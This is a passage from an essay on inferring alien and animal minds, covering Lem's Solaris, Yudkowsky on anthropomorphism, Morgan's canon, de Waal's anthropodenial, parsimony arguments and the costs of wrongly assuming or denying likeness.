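The scientists in Lem's novel have studied this ocean for generations. It produces enormous formations, which they classify as mimoids, symmetriads and asymmetriads, and later human-like visitors. Pierucci and colleagues point out that these creations have enough structure to study, but nobody can tell what part they play in the ocean's thinking. Researchers would face a similar problem with the xeno-representations that might exist in language models.

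The visitors resemble people from the scientists' memories. They might be gifts, experiments or punishments, or not meant for the scientists at all. The explorer could test a translation by pointing out the hose. But the ocean seldom reacts the same way twice to the same experiment, so the scientists can't rule out any of these explanations.

Davidson could reasonably say that the scientists in Lem's *Solaris* have no grounds for calling anything the ocean does language, but they do have grounds for suspecting that it has a mind. The planet orbits two suns on a path that should be unstable, yet the ocean seems to keep it steady. The scientists can make sense of this because it looks like self-preservation. Even in a novel about a mind that nobody can understand, Lem gave the ocean what looks like a familiar instrumental goal.

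## Projection and the range of possible minds

Lem's scientists can treat the ocean's steady orbit as self-preservation, but they may only be reading a human motive into something quite different. With so little evidence, what we conclude depends largely on whether we assume that another mind resembles ours until something suggests otherwise, or that it doesn't.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, thinks people assume far too readily that other minds are like ours. In *Humans in Funny Suits* (Read the Sequences), he complains that television aliens usually have human minds as well as human shapes. He counts even a creature of pure crystal as a human in a funny suit if it thinks like a modern English speaker.

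Yudkowsky thinks we imagine aliens as human-like because of how we predict other people. Nobody can calculate what something as complicated as a human brain will do, so we use our own brain as the model. We imagine having the other person's beliefs and being in their situation, and notice what we would then want to do. He calls this empathic inference. It works fairly well on humans because their brains contain much the same machinery as ours. When we apply it to an alien, we predict what a human would do in the alien's position, so we imagine aliens that lose their tempers when humans would and scowl when they are angry.

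People also can't use empathic inference to imagine an emotion they have never felt. Yudkowsky describes an alien watching the Marx Brothers with no idea why anyone would want to watch them. He tells readers not to pity the alien, since they have never "antled", a made-up verb for something that humans neither do nor miss.

People can also learn about other minds by observing them. Researchers learned what macaque screams meant by noting when macaques screamed, but they needed years of observation to correct the first guess. Nobody has observed an alien, so we can't yet use this method on one.

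### Why humans are so alike

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky argues from genetics that human brains share their machinery. The argument concerns complex adaptations, which are traits such as eyes that need many genes working together. Suppose a trait needs six genes and 10% of the population carries each one. An individual's chance of having all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, so the trait hardly ever appears and selection can't favour it. If 99% carry each gene, the chance is 94%. Sex reshuffles genes in every generation, so a complex adaptation can be inherited reliably only if nearly everyone already has the genes for it. Yudkowsky allows one exception, for differences between the sexes.

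Tooby and Cosmides had made this argument in more detail in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). They accept that everyone is genetically unique, but argue that people differ mostly in degree, within mechanisms that everyone has. Two people may differ in how easily they become anxious, for example, but both have the machinery for anxiety. Tooby and Cosmides suspect that parasites explain much of the remaining variety, because a parasite adapted to one person's biochemistry will do less well in a neighbour with a different one.

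The rule has exceptions. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a gene can spread even if only 20% of the population carries the gene it depends on, provided it does no harm in the others. Selection for it is then five times weaker, but may still be strong enough. Genes can also be inherited together. In ruffs, a wading bird, most males defend a small display territory, some display alongside them without defending one, and a few look like females. Males inherit these differences through a stretch of chromosome that sexual reproduction doesn't break up. So a sexual species can contain more than one inherited way of behaving, though this seems to be unusual.

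Yudkowsky also says, probably too strongly, that people in every known culture show the same basic emotions with the same facial expressions. In 2016 Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea tend to see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners read as fear. The islanders may still feel fear as other people do, but reading faces is apparently harder than Yudkowsky assumed, even within one species.

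Psychological unity explains why empathic inference works among humans, but it isn't evidence of how similar aliens would be to us. Aliens might not even be psychologically similar to one another. If they reproduced by copying themselves, their genes would be passed on together, and lineages with quite different minds could coexist. Such aliens might be bad at guessing one another's feelings and might not habitually imagine themselves in another's place.

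### What the size of the space can tell us

The idea of a space of minds is older than Yudkowsky's essays. Ball (2022) traces it to a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Aaron Sloman, who wanted to bring together what researchers had learned about animals and computers. Sloman hoped people would map the similarities and differences between systems instead of dividing the world into things with minds and things without.

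In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky draws a map of possible minds with all of humanity as a tiny dot. Around it are minds that are smarter than ours but still recognisably people, then whatever those might grow into, and then everything else. He considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion of these, and any one of them could disprove a claim about all minds or prove a claim that at least one mind has some property. He therefore advises against saying that all minds do something or that none do.

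This is good advice, except for claims that are true by logic. Any mind that counts correctly will find that 2 plus 2 is 4. But an argument against a claim about all minds doesn't refute a claim about most of them. A single reckless alien, for example, wouldn't disprove the claim that most aliens would avoid injury.

Even a huge number of minds may not vary much. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) proves that there are infinitely many minds by taking a mind with a favourite number, copying it, and raising the copy's favourite number by one. Repeating this gives an endless series of minds that agree about almost everything except their favourite number. Yampolskiy also thinks human minds are a small and very similar group. That may well be true, but the proof doesn't support this, because it would work even if every mind in the universe were nearly human.

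Yudkowsky suggests that two artificial intelligences might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which at least share ATP synthase, an enzyme that helps supply cells with energy. Phil Goetz replied in the comments that this confuses building blocks with what is built from them. *Hamlet* and an English restaurant menu both contain the word "the", but they are less alike than two novels from different countries. Similarly, an alien with none of our enzymes might think much more like us than a petunia does.

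To say what aliens are probably like, we need to know how minds arise. Suppose that twenty yes-or-no traits describe a mind completely, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible minds. Five of the traits are abilities, such as learning from experience, and the other fifteen are values, such as caring about one's young. If every mind is equally likely, an alien has a 1 in 32 chance of having all five of our abilities. Now suppose that natural selection has no effect on values but gives an alien a 90% chance of having each ability, because species that lack one seldom survive long. The last row of the table shows the case where selection also gives the alien a 60% chance of sharing each of our values.

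| How minds arise | Same five abilities | Same fifteen values | Same in everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mind is equally likely | 3% | 0.003% | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| Selection favours our abilities | 59% | 0.003% | About 1 in 55,000 |
| Selection also slightly favours our values | 59% | 0.05% | About 1 in 3,600 |

In all three rows, the space of possible minds is the same size and minds with our five abilities make up 3% of it. With selection, however, they make up most of the minds that actually exist.

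Real evolution is even less like a random draw, because it builds new things by modifying old ones. Hands and feet have much the same bones in slightly different arrangements, and the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike. Yet counting arguments often treat every protein or body part as unrelated to every other, as segyges points out in the blog post *counting arguments and ai*. Species also tend to move towards designs that they can reach by small improvements, so evolution may never produce most of the possible designs.

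Yudkowsky could accept all this and reply that selection makes abilities alike far more than it makes values alike. Tooby and Cosmides point out that the smell of excrement repels people but attracts dung flies. Both species benefit from detecting it, but whether a species finds it pleasant depends on its way of life. Bonobos and chimpanzees are similarly clever yet treat their neighbours very differently. And if Bostrom is right that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, becoming cleverer wouldn't make two species' values more alike.

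The reply is right about many values, but the table exaggerates its force. Sharing all fifteen values is a strict test that two people might fail. In the last row, an average alien would still share nine of them. The table also assumes that each value varies independently, but some may occur together. On Freitas's account, a species that raises a few helpless young is likely to love them, and it might well teach and mourn them too. If the fifteen values came in three groups of five, and an alien had an even chance of sharing each group, it would have a 1 in 8 chance of sharing them all. We don't know which of these assumptions is closest to the truth, so we can't use the size of the space of possible minds to judge whether aliens would share our values.

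### Morgan's canon and anthropodenial

Researchers have argued for more than a century about what to assume about animal minds by default. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed the rule now called Morgan's canon, which forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could have produced it. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, used to let himself out by lifting the latch of a gate with his head. Morgan had watched him discover the trick by accident and gradually get better at it, but a passer-by who saw only the result might have concluded that Tony understood latches.

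People often take the canon as advice to prefer the simplest explanation, which *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, a history of the rule, calls a misrepresentation. Morgan warned that a simple explanation needn't be true. "The dog understands latches" is in one way simpler than a long account of trial and error. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes another reading, on which the canon guards against anthropomorphism by requiring researchers to show that basic mechanisms can't explain a behaviour before they attribute anything more humanlike to the animal.

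That protection is useful only if researchers would otherwise tend to see too much of themselves in animals. The primatologist Frans de Waal thinks many of them make the opposite mistake. In *Are we in anthropodenial?* (1997), he coined "anthropodenial" for blindness to humanlike traits in other animals, or to animal-like traits in ourselves. His examples include Binti Jua, a gorilla at Brookfield Zoo near Chicago. In 1996 a three-year-old boy fell about 20 feet into her enclosure. She picked him up, sat with him in her lap, patted his back, and carried him to a door. Some scientists suggested that her maternal instinct had misfired, since people had raised her and taught her mothering with a stuffed toy. De Waal replies that she already had her own infant on her back and was unlikely to mistake a blond boy in sneakers for a young gorilla. He adds that if a man rescued an injured dog, nobody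 would cite his childhood around kennels to deny that he cared.

The comparison with the man is fair, but we can't tell from one rescue why Binti Jua acted as she did. De Waal argues more generally that humans and apes separated recently, and that when two closely related species behave alike, it takes fewer assumptions to suppose they share the same kind of mental process than to suppose a large gap opened between them.

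De Waal wants researchers to treat humanlike explanations of animal behaviour as guesses to test, because first impressions can be wrong. A rhesus monkey that seems to grin is showing submission, and a chimpanzee that runs grunting towards another may be about to embrace it. If a chimpanzee seems to give a false alarm so that it can steal food, researchers can work out what else it should do if it means to deceive. Smits, in *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, accuses him of replacing one dogma with another. That criticism would be fair against anyone who accepted humanlike explanations without testing them.

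Morgan may also have had a better argument for his canon than critics usually recognize. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, find that it assumes that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If Tony's ancestors could already solve problems like the latch by trial and error, understanding latches would have given them no further advantage in solving those problems. So Tony's trick gives us no reason to think that dogs evolved such understanding.

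Both assumptions are weaker for aliens. Our ranking of faculties as higher or lower comes from studying life on Earth, and an alien might reason well without learning by trial and error as dogs do. A faculty that evolved for one purpose may also help with another. An animal whose ability to understand its companions' intentions evolved because it aided cooperation could also use it to steal from them.

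### Counting evolutionary changes

The philosopher Elliott Sober has tried to work out when parsimony supports Morgan and when it supports de Waal. In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, Sober (2000) considers someone who notices that a mental state accompanies their own behaviour, sees another creature behave in the same way, and infers that it has the same state. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003), a person sensibly infers from their own navel that other people have navels. They can do so because we know something about how navels come about, but someone born in March has no such basis for inferring that everyone else was born then too.

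Shared ancestry can provide that kind of knowledge about minds. According to de Waal, a chimpanzee will sometimes put an arm around the victim of an attack and pat his back. Humans do this out of sympathy. Suppose that our more distant ancestors didn't do it. If chimpanzees also act out of sympathy, then sympathy need only have evolved once, before the two lineages split, whereas any other cause would mean that two mechanisms had evolved. Biologists who reconstruct family trees usually prefer the history with fewer changes, so here they should prefer the one in which both species feel sympathy.

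The result is different if those distant ancestors already comforted each other through some simpler mechanism. Sympathy might then have replaced that mechanism before the split, or afterwards in the human lineage alone. Each history requires one change, so neither is more parsimonious. Researchers therefore need to know how more distant relatives behave before they use the argument.

The argument is useful for an uplifted chimpanzee, but only for what it inherited, because any sympathy that engineers added would have a different history. It is much less useful for an octopus. If an uplifted octopus comforted a companion, its lineage and ours would almost certainly have acquired that behaviour separately, which requires two changes whether or not the octopus feels sympathy. An alien shares no ancestor with us, so any likeness must have arisen twice, and we can't tell by counting changes whether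 the same feeling lies behind the same behaviour.

A rough calculation shows how much shared ancestry matters. Suppose a common ancestor was as likely as not to have some trait, and each of two descendants independently has a 90% chance of matching the ancestor, whether by having the trait or by lacking it. If we are one of those descendants and have the trait, the chance that the other has it too is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. If the lineages separated so long ago that each has only a 60% chance of matching the ancestor, the figure is 52%. With no common ancestor, our having the trait leaves the chance at 50%.

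The figure for aliens is slightly unfair, since our having a trait shows that evolution can produce it. If we began by treating every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely, finding the trait in one species would raise the chance that the next unrelated species has it from 50% to 67%. But this assumes that we chose the trait without knowing whether we had it. We ask whether aliens have a sense of humour because we have one, and we don't think to ask about traits we have never encountered. An alien with its own list of traits could use the same reasoning to expect us to share all its peculiarities.

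### Aliens made in our image

People have often projected human traits and technology onto aliens. Djorgovski describes how the New York newspaper *The Sun* reported in 1835 that an astronomer had seen furry, bat-winged people on the Moon. Early in the twentieth century, Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi all thought they had picked up radio signals from Mars, and Marconi thought the Martians were sending the letter M in Morse code. The inventors were listening at frequencies that can't pass through the Earth's upper atmosphere. Djorgovski concludes that people expect aliens to use whatever technology humans have just invented. He suggests that humans may be unable to imagine anything truly alien because life on Earth has shaped how they think.

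Marconi's mistake is better evidence of projection than most films are. Film-makers have to pay for costumes and keep an audience interested, so they may choose humanlike aliens even if they can imagine stranger ones. Marconi had no such reason to hear Morse code. Djorgovski's examples also come from a selective history, so we can't use them to estimate how often projection misleads people. Projection is sometimes correct. In 1686 the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle supposed that other stars have planets, as our Sun does, and astronomers have now confirmed thousands of these planets.

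Psychologists can already study what people believe about aliens. Döbler and Carbon cite research in which people who felt their lives lacked meaning were more inclined to believe that unidentified objects in the sky are extraterrestrial. In other experiments, a fictional alien's gender, moral behaviour and communal traits, such as warmth, affected how human it seemed to people. Döbler and Carbon consider such studies only a rough guide to how people would react to real contact.

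They also borrow an idea from psychoanalysis: people find it hard to bear not knowing what another being wants from them, so they imagine a saviour or a conqueror. This might be true of some people, but it is hard to test because it would explain why people imagine friendly aliens and hostile ones equally well. Their warning about hindsight is more useful. People tend to see past events as inevitable, so they easily assume that any intelligent species would follow the human path to radio and spaceflight.

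Knowing why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is false. Someone might believe in friendly aliens out of loneliness, and friendly aliens might still exist. Döbler and Carbon add that it is also human-centred to assume that nothing about life on Earth applies elsewhere, since this treats us as a special case. The reasoning behind the Copernican principle is similar. A writer who makes every alien incomprehensible may also be projecting, if the writer has simply reversed whatever seems most human.

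### Which mistake costs more

We can be wrong by assuming a likeness that isn't there (anthropomorphism) or by denying one that is (anthropodenial). The *A Way with Words* dictionary entry for "anthropodenial" quotes G. A. Bradshaw and Robert Sapolsky, who classed anthropodenial as a type I error and anthropomorphism as a type II error. A type I error means rejecting a true starting assumption, and a type II error means keeping a false one. Bradshaw and Sapolsky therefore start from the assumption that humans and other animals share a given trait, whereas someone who started from Morgan's canon would swap the labels.

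De Waal asks which of the two risks we would rather take, and answers that there is no simple rule. One reason is that the loss from each error depends on the decision. Let p be the probability that the likeness is real, A the loss from assuming it when it is absent, and D the loss from denying it when it is present. Acting as if the likeness is real has the lower expected loss when pD is greater than (1 − p)A, or equivalently when p is greater than A/(A + D).

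Suppose a surgeon is about to operate on an uplifted octopus that can't yet talk, and doesn't know whether it feels pain. If giving an unnecessary anaesthetic does 1 unit of harm and withholding a needed one does 19, the surgeon should give the anaesthetic if the chance that the octopus feels pain is above 5%. Now suppose aliens arrive and make what looks like a friendly gesture. If trusting hostile aliens does 19 units of harm and offending friendly ones does 1, we should be more than 95% sure of their goodwill before relying on it. So the same person can reasonably presume that an alien feels pain without presuming that it is kind. These numbers are invented, and the first threshold would be higher if the anaesthetic might kill the octopus.

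Denying pain has done harm even within our own species. As late as the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia, partly because many doctors doubted that babies felt pain as adults do. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported that premature babies who received a strong painkiller during heart surgery had smaller stress responses and fewer complications afterwards. Doctors would find an alien's pain even easier to doubt, because an alien, unlike a baby, would share neither our ancestry nor our kind of nerves.

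Assuming too much likeness can also hurt the creature people are trying to understand. A visitor who mistakes a rhesus monkey's bared teeth for a smile may move closer and frighten it further. People can make both mistakes at once, as Freitas's visitors would if they mistook the misery of badweather for lust.
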